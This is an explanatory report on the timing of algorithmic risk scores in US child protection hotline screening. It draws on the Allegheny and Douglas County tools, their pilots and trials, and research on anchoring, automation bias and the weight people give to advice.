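# When to show a risk score to a screener: at the start or after a first judgement

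## How a risk score enters a screening decision

Child protection agencies in the United States do not investigate every report of suspected abuse or neglect. A screener, either one person or a team, screens each report in, which sends it on for investigation, or screens it out, which closes it without one. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) gives the average share screened in as 54.5% in 2019, across the 45 states that publish figures for both outcomes.

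Some agencies now also give the screener a risk score, a number computed from past records that ranks cases by how likely a specific outcome is, such as a child's removal from home within two years. These agencies have to decide whether screeners see the score before they study the case, while they are weighing it, or after they have made a first decision. Supporters of showing it early want it to inform the screener's reading of the case, while supporters of showing it late fear that it will replace that reading.

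Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which takes in Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It was the first automated tool of its kind in child protection, and the county and its contractors have published enough about it that one can trace a report through the process step by step. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract, which matters more for their findings about its effects than for their account of the procedure.)

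### From the telephone call to the decision

In Allegheny County, a risk score plays a part only when the law gives screeners discretion over a report. The county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) sets out the rules. For reports of abuse or severe neglect, which made up 17% of the county's reports in 2015, an investigation must begin within 24 hours, whatever the screener thinks. Pennsylvania classes milder concerns as "general protective services". For example, a teacher might call the county, either directly or through the state hotline, ChildLine, about a nine-year-old who keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. The screener and a supervisor can close such a report, open an investigation, or order a field screen, which checks on the child's safety before they decide.

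The screener starts by collecting information. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (Hornby Zeller Associates, 2018), an evaluation that the county commissioned, lists four sources: the caller, the child welfare case system, the county's data warehouse, and public court and jail databases. Before the county introduced the tool, staff estimated that this work took 25 to 35 minutes on average. Some searched the warehouse for nearly every report, others for less than half. The warehouse holds hundreds of items on the people in a report. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool as a way to condense them, intended for cases where the call itself leaves the risk unclear.

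A risk score could appear only after staff have established who belongs to the household, because the model requires that information. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2018) expected staff to establish identities and relationships a few hours after the call. By then, the person who answered the telephone has heard the caller's account. Only somebody else, such as a supervisor or a team that meets later, could see the score before knowing anything about the case.

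According to a research summary that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published in April 2024, the screener completes the file on the people involved, the allegations, and the child's risk and safety, and then generates the score. In the tool's early years, screeners rated risk and safety each on a scale from 1 to 3 and could not change the ratings after viewing the score. One screener told Hornby Zeller Associates that staff should be able to adjust them later.

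Staff generate the score with one click. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), they must do this before they finalise a decision, though in April 2017 about a tenth of reports produced no score because the county had no more than basic demographic data on the family. The screener then recommends screening the report in or out, and the supervisor approves or changes the recommendation. If the teacher's report is screened in, the investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

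Screeners have not always followed this order. In late 2017, when they were short-staffed and calls had increased, they sorted new reports into three piles (serious, possibly serious, probably not serious) before running the tool. When they ran it, sometimes a week or two later, some reports in the last pile had high scores. The department has since monitored how long each report goes unscored. Even under normal conditions, three screeners in a survey of 18 said they did not use the score because they had formed their recommendation before running the tool. An agency therefore has much less control over when screeners make up their minds than over when the software displays a score.

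### What the number stands for

The score is a rank from 1 to 20, not a probability. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains that each score covers 5% of child-referrals (one child in one report). A child who scores 20 is therefore in the top 5% for the predicted chance that a court will order removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The original version also predicted whether someone would report the child again after a screen-out. The county dropped that prediction in November 2018, partly because high values could reflect custody disputes and other situations that generate repeated calls.

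The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the outcome as "harm" within two years, which is looser than what the model predicts. Staff have also misunderstood the word "risk". One told Hornby Zeller Associates that colleagues took it to mean imminent danger of serious harm, but the score covers the next two years. The nine-year-old may be in no danger tonight and still have a high score if the family has a long history with the county.

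That history comes from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. The second version of the model added the current allegations, at the screeners' request. Race is not a predictor. The model scores every child in the household, but the screener sees only the highest score, which pushes the displayed scores up. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of child-referrals, but 24% of all reports met the conditions for the high-risk protocol, which begins at 18. Given a random child whom a court later removed and a random child who stayed at home, the second version gives the removed child the higher score about 76% of the time. This makes the score useful, but the model still makes enough errors that a screener could know better in many cases.

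### Timing, and three choices that are not timing

In upfront display, the screener sees the score before reading or discussing the case. In mid-process display, the screener sees it after reading the report but before finishing deliberation. In end-of-process display, the screener first commits to a provisional judgement (a decision or estimate made without the score) and may revise it after seeing the score. A score shown in the last minute of a discussion is still mid-process if nobody has committed to an answer.

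| Where the score appears | What the screener has by then | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| As a supervisor or team opens the file | Nothing | Upfront |
| After the call and the search of records | The allegation and the family's history | Mid-process |
| After the risk and safety ratings (Allegheny's procedure) | The same, with two ratings on file | Mid-process |
| After a recorded recommendation | A provisional judgement | End-of-process |

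In Allegheny's procedure, the screener sees the score mid-process. The procedure also slightly resembles end-of-process display, because the locked ratings preserve what the screener thought about risk and safety, though not whether the screener would have investigated. A supervisor weighs the screener's notes, the recommendation and the score together, so a supervisor who first meets the case in that file has something close to upfront display. One county using one tool can therefore have two timings.

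Teams have more freedom over when to see the score. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a Colorado county where a team reviews most reports the day after they arrive, with the score available, and decides after a minute or two of discussion. Such a team could see the score at any of the three points, and Douglas County, Colorado, tried showing it both first and last.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compare decisions before and after August 2016. This gives evidence about the effect of having the tool, but not about the effect of showing staff the score at a different time, because the comparison does not vary the timing.

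The display can also change without changing when the score is shown. Allegheny first showed the score on a picture of a thermometer and later on a horizontal bar that shades from green to red. The county in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a similar tool, shows workers the highest score in a prominent place, each child's own score beside it, and a chart of how often children at each score level enter foster care within two years. With that chart, a worker can turn a rank of 17 into a chance of removal, which isn't possible with the number alone.

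Allegheny's software selects "screen in" by default when the score is above 17 and the household includes a child under 16, and it displays "High-Risk Protocol" in place of the number. A supervisor can override the selection but must justify the change in writing. A low-risk protocol, which the county added in November 2018, favors screening out. Between December 2016 and November 2018, under the first version of the tool, staff screened in 61% of the reports that carried the high-risk flag.

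It is unclear how much the default adds. The department wrote in 2019 that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model". Rittenhouse and colleagues, however, find that the tool's effect on racial disparities was concentrated among high-risk reports, and they warn that a score without a default might have different effects. Allegheny introduced the score and the high-risk flag together, so its records do not cleanly separate their effects. Studies of timing can have the same problem. If an agency moved the score to the end of the process and removed the default in the same month, it would not know which change had altered its decisions.

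### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

Three ideas from psychology lie behind the dispute over timing, and people often run them together.

Anchoring occurs when a number someone has seen shifts their later estimate toward it. It can affect even people who have read the whole file and believe the number made no difference.

Automation bias is reliance on an automated aid in place of one's own checking. The aid's errors then become the user's errors.

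Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that support a view one already holds. That view may come from a risk score, the caller's tone of voice, or the screener's first impression.

In the nine-year-old's case, the score might be 17 because the county's database has attached a stranger's jail record to the father. An anchored screener would read everything and find the mistake, but still put the chance of removal at 30%, when she would have said 15% if she had not seen the 17. A screener with automation bias would not open the jail record, assuming the tool had accounted for it, so the stranger's sentence would count against the father. A screener with confirmation bias might open every record, but because he decided during the call that the parents were neglectful, he would treat a missed dental appointment as proof and dismiss the news that a grandmother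 cooks supper every night.

An evaluator would have to look for anchoring in the estimates, automation bias in the searches that staff skip, and confirmation bias in the facts that they write down or leave out. Skipped searches are easy to misread as automation bias. More than 60% of the screeners whom Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed said that they rarely or never searched further when the score was high, but most of them explained that they had already done their searches before running the tool. One screener's comment that the score "stands for what is pulled" is closer to automation bias.

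Confirmation bias can affect the screener whether she sees the score at the start or after a first judgement. If she sees it at the start, she may set out to confirm it. If she has already made a judgement, she has a position to defend, and may welcome a score that agrees with it and explain away one that does not.

### Weight of advice

Researchers who want to know how far a piece of advice moves a person often use a ratio, the weight of advice:

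weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a screener first estimates the chance of removal at 20%, then sees the tool's figure of 40% and settles on 25%. The weight of advice is (25 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.25, which means the screener moved a quarter of the way to the tool's figure. A value of 0 means the estimate did not change, and a value of 1 means the screener adopted the tool's figure. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It also does not measure whether the change was wise, since a screener who adopts a wrong figure gets a 1, just like one who adopts a correct figure.

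All three quantities have to be on the same scale. Allegheny's screeners gave ratings from 1 to 3, saw a rank from 1 to 20, and ended with a yes or a no. Measuring the ratio with working screeners would require asking them for a numerical estimate before and after showing them the tool's prediction in the same units.

When a screener sees the score at the start, she records no first estimate, so a researcher can't measure how far the score moved her. If she sees a score of 40% and settles on 35%, she might have said 35% without any help, in which case the score had no effect. Or she might have said 10%, in which case it moved her most of the way to 40%. The record would be the same in both cases. Comparing early and late display therefore requires a measure that does not depend on a first estimate. One candidate is alignment with the score, which is how strongly final decisions rise and fall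 with the score, whether or not it is right.

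## Douglas County's trial of showing the score first and last

Douglas County, Colorado, tried showing staff a risk score at the start of the process and showing it at the end before it adopted the score in 2019. The county is a wealthy, fast-growing suburb of Denver, with 346,000 residents in 2018. Referrals, the county's term for reports of suspected abuse or neglect, rose with its population. In early 2017 the county commissioned the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, to find out whether a predictive model could help staff sort them. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers built the tool and how the county chose when staff would see the score.

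The researchers first scored referrals that staff had already decided between January 2016 and April 2017. Staff had screened in 46% of the children with a score of 1, the lowest, though only 0.3% of those children entered a placement outside the home within two years. They had screened out more than 40% of the children with a score of 20, the highest, and 27% of those came back in a new referral and entered a placement within two years. The county therefore had reason to want some decisions changed at both ends of the scale. It also insisted from the start that the score would only be one more piece of information for staff. These aims can conflict when an agency chooses when to show the score, because the timing that changes the most decisions may also be the one under which staff think least for themselves.

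The Douglas County Decision Aide produces the same kind of score as Allegheny's tool. It uses child welfare and public benefit records but, unlike Allegheny's tool, does not use parents' criminal records.

### The RED team meeting

Colorado requires counties to screen referrals through RED ("Read, Evaluate, Direct") teams. In Douglas County, these teams handled about 85% of referrals. The rest needed an immediate response, did not meet the conditions for an assessment, or concerned a "Youth-in-Crisis", which a supervisor decides alone.

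A RED team has at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, who must reach a consensus. Two or three teams meet each morning to work through the previous day's referrals. Their members change daily and come from a pool of about 30 frontline staff and 10 supervisors and managers. The team's supervisor approves each decision, and a second supervisor reviews any decision to screen out a child under six.

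In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used recordings of these meetings to time each stage. Teams first spent an average of about three minutes looking up the family's history, including the parents' court records and the children's earlier contact with child protection. They then spent an average of four and a half minutes reading the new report and just under three deliberating. A whole referral took about 12 minutes on average, but some took one minute and others 40.

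The Decision Aide relies on a state database that matches people to their records once a night, so staff cannot get a score until the day after the call. Staff therefore cannot use it in emergencies, but a RED team can still look at the score before opening the file.

### The mock meetings and the pilot

About three months before the launch, the researchers held mock RED team meetings with caseworkers, supervisors and county leaders. They used recent local referrals, which they had scored after the fact. The county's original decision had matched the score in only some of these. Participants discussed each referral and made a decision, then saw the score and discussed whether to change it. Finally, the researchers told them what the real team had decided and what had happened in the case over the following months.

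The participants largely agreed that the scores helped them look beyond the details of the allegation, consider the family's history and think more critically. Several times, a participant described how they would have thought differently without the score. These comments are encouraging, but the mock meetings showed the score only at the end of the process, so participants had no other timing to compare it with. Vaithianathan and colleagues also do not report how many decisions changed. Participants learned the outcome soon after seeing the score, so a few memorable cases could have made the tool look better or worse than it would in ordinary work, where the outcome takes months to emerge.

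The mock teams sometimes reached a different decision from the real team on the same referral. Two teams can therefore disagree about a referral for reasons unrelated to when they see a score, and a study of timing has to separate this disagreement from the effect of timing.

The county still had to decide whether to show the score before the team discussed a case or at the end, just before it recorded its decision. Vaithianathan and colleagues list arguments for each option. An early score could save time and reduce confirmation bias, while a late one might promote critical thinking. There was also a fear of automation bias, in which a team that saw a high score at the start would screen the referral in "without any further thought".

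To decide when teams should see the risk score, the county ran a four-week pilot after a three-hour staff training session. The tool produced a score for every report, and each week the teams were told when to look at it. In weeks "1-2", they saw the score before discussing the allegations and the family's history. In weeks "2-4", they had to deliberate and make a preliminary decision before obtaining it. Both published ranges include week 2, so the teams may have switched partway through that week, or the second phase may have begun in week 3.

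At the end of the pilot, the county chose to show the score last. RED teams would work as usual and see the score only after reaching a decision. Supervisors who handled Youth-in-Crisis referrals would also receive it, though Vaithianathan and colleagues do not specify when. They also do not explain which argument persuaded the county. The choice fits the county's wish to disrupt existing practice as little as possible, since a team that sees the score last can run the rest of its meeting as before.

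The county was similarly cautious about the investigators who take over after a screen-in, and withheld the score from them. Investigators given the score would see it before the first visit, as in upfront display, and their own clinical judgement might suffer. Withholding it carried a risk too, because an investigator might not understand why a team had sent on a referral with a seemingly harmless allegation, and might miss the chance to offer the family help. The county also planned to avoid assigning a case to anyone who had sat on the RED team that screened it.

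### Why the pilot cannot measure the effect of timing

The pilot could help the county find out whether each routine was workable, but it could not establish whether the timing changed decisions, because every team used early display first and late display second. By the second phase, staff had used the tool for a week or more and had some sense of how often its scores surprised them. If they then followed the score less closely, the later display might have been the reason, but they might equally have done so because the novelty had worn off or because they had learned the tool's limits. The referrals in the later weeks may also have been different. To separate these explanations, the county would have had to assign early and late display at random over the same weeks.

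The county's evidence was feedback, and most of what is known about it concerns early display. In a focus group at the end of week one, staff discussed what it was like to know the score before deciding and what they thought of the graphic that showed it. They had not yet tried late display in live work. Vaithianathan and colleagues mention that the county gathered more feedback during the pilot, but they do not report its content. Their evaluation chapter describes the randomised trial that followed and gives no figures from the pilot.

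Two simple measurements would have been more useful than feedback. The share of high-scoring referrals that teams screened in during each phase would have helped test the fear of thoughtless screen-ins, and the length of the meetings would have helped test the hope of saving time. Feedback is a poor substitute for the first measurement because people often do not notice when a number has anchored their judgement.

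Even with random assignment, four weeks would have been too short to detect anything but a large effect. In the meetings that researchers later recorded, each team discussed about five referrals. At that rate, two or three teams meeting each morning would discuss 100 to 150 referrals in two weeks. The county historically screened in 60% to 70% of referrals, so a comparison between two groups that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 to 19 percentage points or more. Few of those referrals would have had the very high scores that worried staff.

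### The randomised trial

The county introduced the tool in February 2019 in a year-long randomised trial, according to the developers' project page, the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Christopher Wildeman and Maria Fitzpatrick, then both at Cornell University, evaluated it independently of the developers. Each morning, an administrator used an online randomiser to decide which RED teams could see the score. These teams looked at it after their initial discussion and assessment, while the other teams worked as usual. The evaluators asked the county to log each meeting's start and end times and screening decisions, and to record some meetings.

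The trial therefore compared showing the score at the end of the process with not showing it at all. No teams were assigned to see the score first, so the results cannot show whether early display would have had a larger or smaller effect. The other Colorado trial, reported in *Better Together?*, also compared access to a score with no access.

Team membership changed daily, so a caseworker could see scores on Monday and sit in a team without them on Tuesday. What she learned on Monday, such as how strongly a long history raises a score, could still influence her on Tuesday. This would make the two groups of teams more alike and shrink the measured effect.

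Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Wildeman published the results in 2025 in *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. All three also co-wrote the study of the recordings, in which Eiermann and colleagues describe the tool's impact as "unexpectedly modest". Teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. The suggested explanation is that staff became more concerned about leaving a child in danger. This summary gives no sample size, effect size or statistical power, so "modest" is hard to interpret. The estimate could be precise and close to zero, which would mean that a late score changes little, or it could be small with a margin of error wide enough to allow for a large effect.

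The county's review plans also make the result harder to interpret. If a RED team recommended screening out a high-scoring referral, the intake manager and an administrator were to review it as it came up. They planned only periodic, retrospective reviews of low-scoring referrals that teams had screened in. A team that changed its decision to screen out a high-scoring referral might therefore have been responding to the score itself or to the prospect of a review. In one recorded meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their screen-out "because of the score".

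Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites two more findings from a 2023 version of the trial paper. Staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources, and the tool cut the time to process each referral by about 5%, or 36 seconds on a 12-minute referral.

A time saving is surprising when the score is shown at the end, because by then the team has done its reading and most of its discussion, and looking up the score adds a step. Perhaps a score that matched the team's decision quickly ended the remaining discussion. Teams may also have deliberated less because they knew a score was coming, in which case showing it late would not fully keep the score from influencing their earlier thinking. The 5% figure doesn't show which explanation is right, but separate timings for each stage of the meeting could.

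### Inside the recorded meetings

The county videotaped 52 RED team meetings soon after it introduced the tool. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 referrals. Eiermann and colleagues had research assistants transcribe these recordings, then grouped the caseworkers' remarks by theme. The caseworkers knew they were being filmed, which could have made them more careful, but they did not know what questions the researchers would ask.

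When the score agreed with the team's decision, the team acknowledged it and moved on. The researchers found no case of anyone questioning a score that matched the team's view. When the score disagreed, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool and kept their decision. They argued that it gave too much weight to the past, was too sensitive to factors such as a parent's drinking, or lacked context. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns "are from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. Other teams justified four screen-outs by pointing out that the families were already in contact with social workers or that the parents already had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

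This uneven scrutiny is consistent with confirmation bias in a team that had already committed to a decision. However, some of the objections were sound. Staff had learned in training that the score did not reflect the current allegations, so a team that had just read about a fresh injury had good reason to discount a low score. Other objections were mistaken, because caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score when the model did not use them. One cannot tell how often the teams were right to stand by their decisions without knowing what later happened to the children.

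Caseworkers paid most attention to very high and very low scores, and middle scores frustrated them. One team looked up the score while still unsure whether a complex referral justified an investigation, but the score was 8, which didn't help them decide. Strictly, this was mid-process display, since the team had not yet committed to an answer. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". An 8 actually predicts low risk, since children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, compared with 35% for those who scored 20. A chart next to the score showed these rates, but in the transcripts caseworkers discussed only the score. They seem to have read the middle of the scale as even odds.

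Some teams guessed the score before looking at it. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed 8 and kept that guess after hearing that the family's history was "not too bad". Staff consistently expected families with long histories to have high scores, which may help explain why a late score changed so little. The score largely summarizes a family's past contact with the authorities, which a RED team looks up first, so by the end of the meeting a high score may add little to what the team has already considered.

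Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the final decision. In the first, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because the report lacked crucial information. After the team saw a score of 16, one caseworker urged the others to take the uncertainty seriously, since no one could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's lacerations. In the second, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker was no longer comfortable with that decision, and the team proposed a single investigation to the colleagues handling the open referral. In the first case at least, the team reconsidered the evidence after seeing the score, as supporters of late display hope teams will.

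Dividing the two changes by all 207 referrals gives too low a rate, because the total includes referrals that went to teams without access to the score. It also includes referrals that arrived after 5 p.m., some of which had no score because the tool ran at the close of business and did not process them the next day. Eiermann and colleagues do not report how many referrals had a score on display. They describe them only as a randomly assigned "subset", and the article has no supplementary material. If half of the 207 had a score on display, the two changes would amount to about 2% of that half. The share of disagreements that ended in a change would be higher, but it cannot be calculated because the article does not report the number of disagreements.

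The researchers also used a logistic regression to test whether screening decisions aligned with the score. They found no significant association (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04) and took this as further evidence that scores rarely led staff to reconsider. The estimate is too imprecise to add much evidence, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.06. If the regression predicts screening in, the odds of a screen-in at a score of 20 could be anywhere from roughly one-sixth to three times the odds at a score of 1.

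Even a more precise estimate would be hard to interpret by itself, because a team can agree with a score it never sees. A long family history, for instance, may both worry the team and raise the score. Measuring the effect of showing the score requires comparing alignment between teams that had it and teams that did not, which the random assignment in Douglas County made possible. A third group of teams that saw the score first would have allowed the trial to test timing as well.

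## The case for showing the score first

The argument for showing the score first is strongest where the score and the screener would disagree. Suppose a team is inclined to screen out the report about the hungry nine-year-old because the allegation sounds mild, but the score is 17. If the team sees the score first, it reads the report knowing that something in the family's history needs explaining, rather than having to reopen a finished discussion when the score appears later.

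Supporters of early display can argue that people hold to a judgement once they have made it, so a score has the least influence when it is shown late. They can also argue that an early summary of the family's history can direct attention to what needs checking, and can save search time when a team has only minutes for each referral. Douglas County had similar reasons for trying early display. The first argument favours early display only if the score deserves more weight than a screener would give it at the end.

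### How far people move after a first judgement

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates to date 15 historical events, then showed them another student's estimate for each and let them revise, with a bonus for accurate final answers. Students moved an average of 27% of the way to the other estimate, a weight of advice of 0.27. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight would have averaged about 0.44. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 37% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description gave no hint of their quality, and 48% when the adviser sounded good.

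The students Yaniv tested gave advice even less weight when they knew the subject well (0.20, against 0.33 for the less knowledgeable half). In his second experiment, knowledgeable students gave advice a weight of 0.33 when it was close to their own estimate, but only 0.17 when it was far away. If screeners behave the same way, an experienced screener will give the least weight to a score shown after her first judgement when it differs most from that judgement, which is when the score could add the most.

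Underweighting advice can add only a little error, however. Seeing the advice reduced the average error in Yaniv's first experiment from 56 years to 45. Adding 0.17 to the weight given to the advice in every answer would have reduced the remaining error by only 3% to 6%, and that gain was not statistically significant.

A small difference in weight can matter more in screening, because screening ends in a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a screener investigates when the chance of removal is at least 28%. She first estimates 20%, and the tool's figure is 40%. If she gives the tool's figure a weight of 0.27, she ends at 25.4% and closes the report. If she gives it a weight of 0.44, she ends at 28.8% and sends the report on. The number of decisions that would change depends on how many cases are this close to the threshold, which experiments on historical dates cannot measure.

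### Why people give advice too little weight

Showing the score earlier will help only if timing contributes to the underweighting, and researchers disagree about the cause.

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. A screener who has read the file can list the facts behind her estimate of 20%, while the tool gives her only a number. This would explain why knowledgeable people discount advice more, since they have more reasons for their own opinions. But a screener who sees the score first will also have read the file by the time she decides, so she will have the same reasons for her own view. If Yaniv is right, an agency might gain more by explaining the score than by showing it sooner.

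Another explanation is that people anchor on their own first estimate. Showing the score first would then help a great deal, because the score would become the anchor instead. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found evidence against this explanation in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*. In their first experiment, participants estimated the calories in a food, saw five other people's estimates, and kept their original answer 52.5% of the time. Their final answers were off by 76 calories on average. In the second experiment, participants saw the food's name and six estimates together, without first giving their own, and were again off by an average of 76 calories. Recording a first estimate therefore seems to have made little difference, though comparing two separate experiments gives only a rough test. Participants may have formed a private opinion as soon as they knew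 what the food was.

A third possibility is commitment, since changing one's mind can mean admitting a mistake or losing face. Yaniv points out that his experiments largely removed these pressures. His students typed their answers privately and did not have to justify them, whereas a RED team member has argued for a decision in front of colleagues and a supervisor. Commitment could therefore be stronger in a county office than in the laboratory, which is a good reason to worry about showing the score late. Showing it at the start or mid-process would remedy this, because at either point nobody has announced a decision yet.

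Some researchers think people give advice too little weight because they distrust it. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) argue in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* that this wariness is sensible, because an adviser's interests rarely match one's own. In one of their experiments, time pressure did not make people more open to advice. They took this as evidence against the idea that people invent reasons to defend an opinion they already hold, since inventing reasons presumably takes time. If distrust is the main cause, a screener who doubts the tool will probably doubt it whether she sees the score at the start or after a first judgement.

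The best support for showing the score first comes from Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's third experiment, in which 92 participants estimated calories with the help of five other people's estimates. Half saw the name of the food from the start. The other half made an estimate from the advice alone, then learned the name and could revise. Their final answers were off by 66 calories on average, compared with 78 for those who saw the name from the start. They changed their estimates about 80% of the time after learning the name, so they had not simply copied the advice.

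The equivalent in child protection would be a team that estimates the risk from the score alone before opening the file. A supervisor or a RED team could do this, but not the person who took the call. The comparison with screening is also imperfect. The calorie advisers came from a pool of similar people, and the average of five advisers' estimates was more accurate than most participants' own estimates. A screener may know something that the score does not reflect, such as a fresh injury. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that suspending judgement matters less when the decision-maker knows more than the advisers.

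### Do people listen more to an algorithm?

Most of this research used human advisers, and people may treat a computer's advice differently. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. Participants also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice when they predicted the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would be attracted to another.

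This slightly weakens the case for early display, because screeners may be more willing to use a late score than the older research suggests. But people can give an algorithm more weight than a human adviser and still give it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had drawn on the estimates of 314 people. They calculated that participants should have adopted its answer outright, but participants moved only about a third of the way towards it.

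Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 people who worked in US national security and to 301 online workers. The professionals relied less on advice, heavily discounting it whether it came from a human or an algorithm, and their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers' when the advice came from an algorithm. Child protection screeners are also professionals, but their expertise is different and they may have better grounds for disagreeing with a tool.

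Participants in these experiments had also not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people became less willing to choose an algorithm after seeing it err. Any screener who uses a tool for long enough will see it err. Their experiments also cannot show whether advice would have had more influence if it had come first, because participants had already made an estimate whenever the researchers measured the weight of advice.

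### Joaquin's experiment on early and late advice

In her University of Georgia master's thesis, *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, Joaquin (2023) directly varied the timing of the advice. She studied conservatism bias, the tendency to react too little to new information. Participants played investors and estimated a start-up's chance of success from ratings of its leadership, technology, market and competitors' strength. They practised on 18 companies, learning the correct answer each time, and then estimated the chances of 13 more, nine of which counted towards the results.

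Joaquin recruited online workers and kept 183 after excluding those who failed attention checks or gave the same answer for every company. She randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw an AI adviser's estimate alongside each company's ratings. Another made an estimate, saw the advice and could then revise. A control group received no advice. Joaquin told both advised groups that the adviser was about 80% accurate, but its advice was always correct. She measured error as the distance between a participant's final estimate and the advice.

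| When the advice appeared | Participants | Mean error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any estimate | 64 | 12.7 |
| After a first estimate | 60 | 18.6 |
| Never | 59 | 20.7 |

Participants who saw the advice first were 5.8 points more accurate than those who saw it afterwards and 8.0 points more accurate than those who never saw it. Both gaps were statistically significant, at about 0.6 and 0.8 of a standard deviation. Late advice reduced the average error by only 2.1 points compared with no advice, which could easily be due to chance.

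The control group rated weak companies too high and strong ones too low, as expected if people underreact to the ratings. Joaquin therefore interprets the early group's smaller errors as less underreaction. However, her measure does not isolate underreaction, because it counts every kind of error, including careless answers.

More importantly, the measure cannot distinguish good judgement from copying. A participant who ignored the ratings and always chose the adviser's figure would have had almost no error. The result is good evidence that early advice had more influence in this task, and that influence improved accuracy because the advice was right. With wrong advice, the same influence could have made the early group the least accurate. Joaquin acknowledges that real algorithms may be biased or inaccurate, and that the value of early advice depends on its quality.

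The early group also saw the advice and the ratings on the same screen, whereas a team using upfront display would see the score before opening the file. Joaquin's review of earlier timing experiments found mixed results, so her own experiment should not settle the question alone.

### Guiding the search or ending it

Joaquin's participants had everything they needed on the screen, but a screener has to decide which records to open and when to stop. Supporters of early display hope the score will improve those choices. In the nine-year-old's case, a team that sees a 17 beside a mild allegation might ask why the score is so high, open the jail record attributed to the father and discover that it belongs to a stranger. A team that saw the score only after its discussion might never have opened that record.

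The main objection is that the team may stop looking once it sees the score. It might take the 17 as a sufficient summary of the family's history and send the report on without opening anything. Similarly, a team that sees a low score might decide that a worrying detail isn't worth following up.

A score of 17 suggests that the family's records are worrying, but the team cannot tell from the number alone whether the cause is a jail record, an earlier investigation or something else. An agency that wants the score to direct the search would probably do better to show which records raised it the most.

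The survey of Allegheny's screeners cannot settle the dispute, because many of them had finished searching before they ran the tool. Useful evidence would show whether screeners find the facts that matter. Counting the records they open would not be enough, because a search could be short either because it was well guided or because the screener abandoned it.

Researchers could test whether an early score guides a screener's search or ends it by using realistic practice cases and randomly assigning screeners to see the score at the start or after a first judgement. Some cases would have a high score caused by a mistaken record, and others a low score despite a serious concern that is hard to find in the file. If an early score guides the search, screeners who see it first should find the mistake and the concern more often, or as often in less time. If it ends the search, they should miss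 more of both. A log of which records they opened would help explain the results.

### How much time an early score could save

Douglas County's teams spent about a quarter of their time on each referral looking up the family's history. Shortening that search could save at most that much, if the team skipped it altogether, and using the score more carefully would save less. Showing the score late already saved a little time, so showing it early instead could save even less.

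Before Allegheny County introduced the tool, its screeners took about half an hour to gather information, so they had more time to save. But some of that work, such as establishing who lives in the household, has to come before the score. The county could save time on the rest only if screeners saw the score before they searched the other records.

The better argument is that an early score could help a team move quickly through low-scoring referrals and leave more time for difficult ones. This is reasonable as long as teams still read every allegation properly. Douglas County's score does not reflect the current allegation, so a child with a new injury and almost no family history could get a low score, and a team that hurried through the referral might miss the injury.

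## The case for showing the score last

Supporters of showing the score last argue that a screener can catch a mistake in the score only if she has a view of the case that the score did not shape. The person who took the call knows things that are not in any database, such as how the caller described a fresh injury. If she sees the score first, it may influence how she reads the file, and the agency will then learn little from her agreement with it.

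Suppose the tool gives low scores to 30 of every 100 children in serious danger, and a screener working alone would also miss 30. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9 children. If the screener follows the score, both will miss the same 30. The true figure would be in between, because a screener and a tool that use the same records will share some mistakes even if she never sees the score. The agency also benefits from the disagreements only if it acts on them, and investigating every family that either one flags would mean more needless investigations.

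Showing the score first is also irreversible, because an agency can't make a screener forget a score she has seen. If she judges first, the agency can still show her the score afterwards. How much this matters depends on how strongly a number affects people who are trying to think for themselves.

### How a number pulls an estimate towards it

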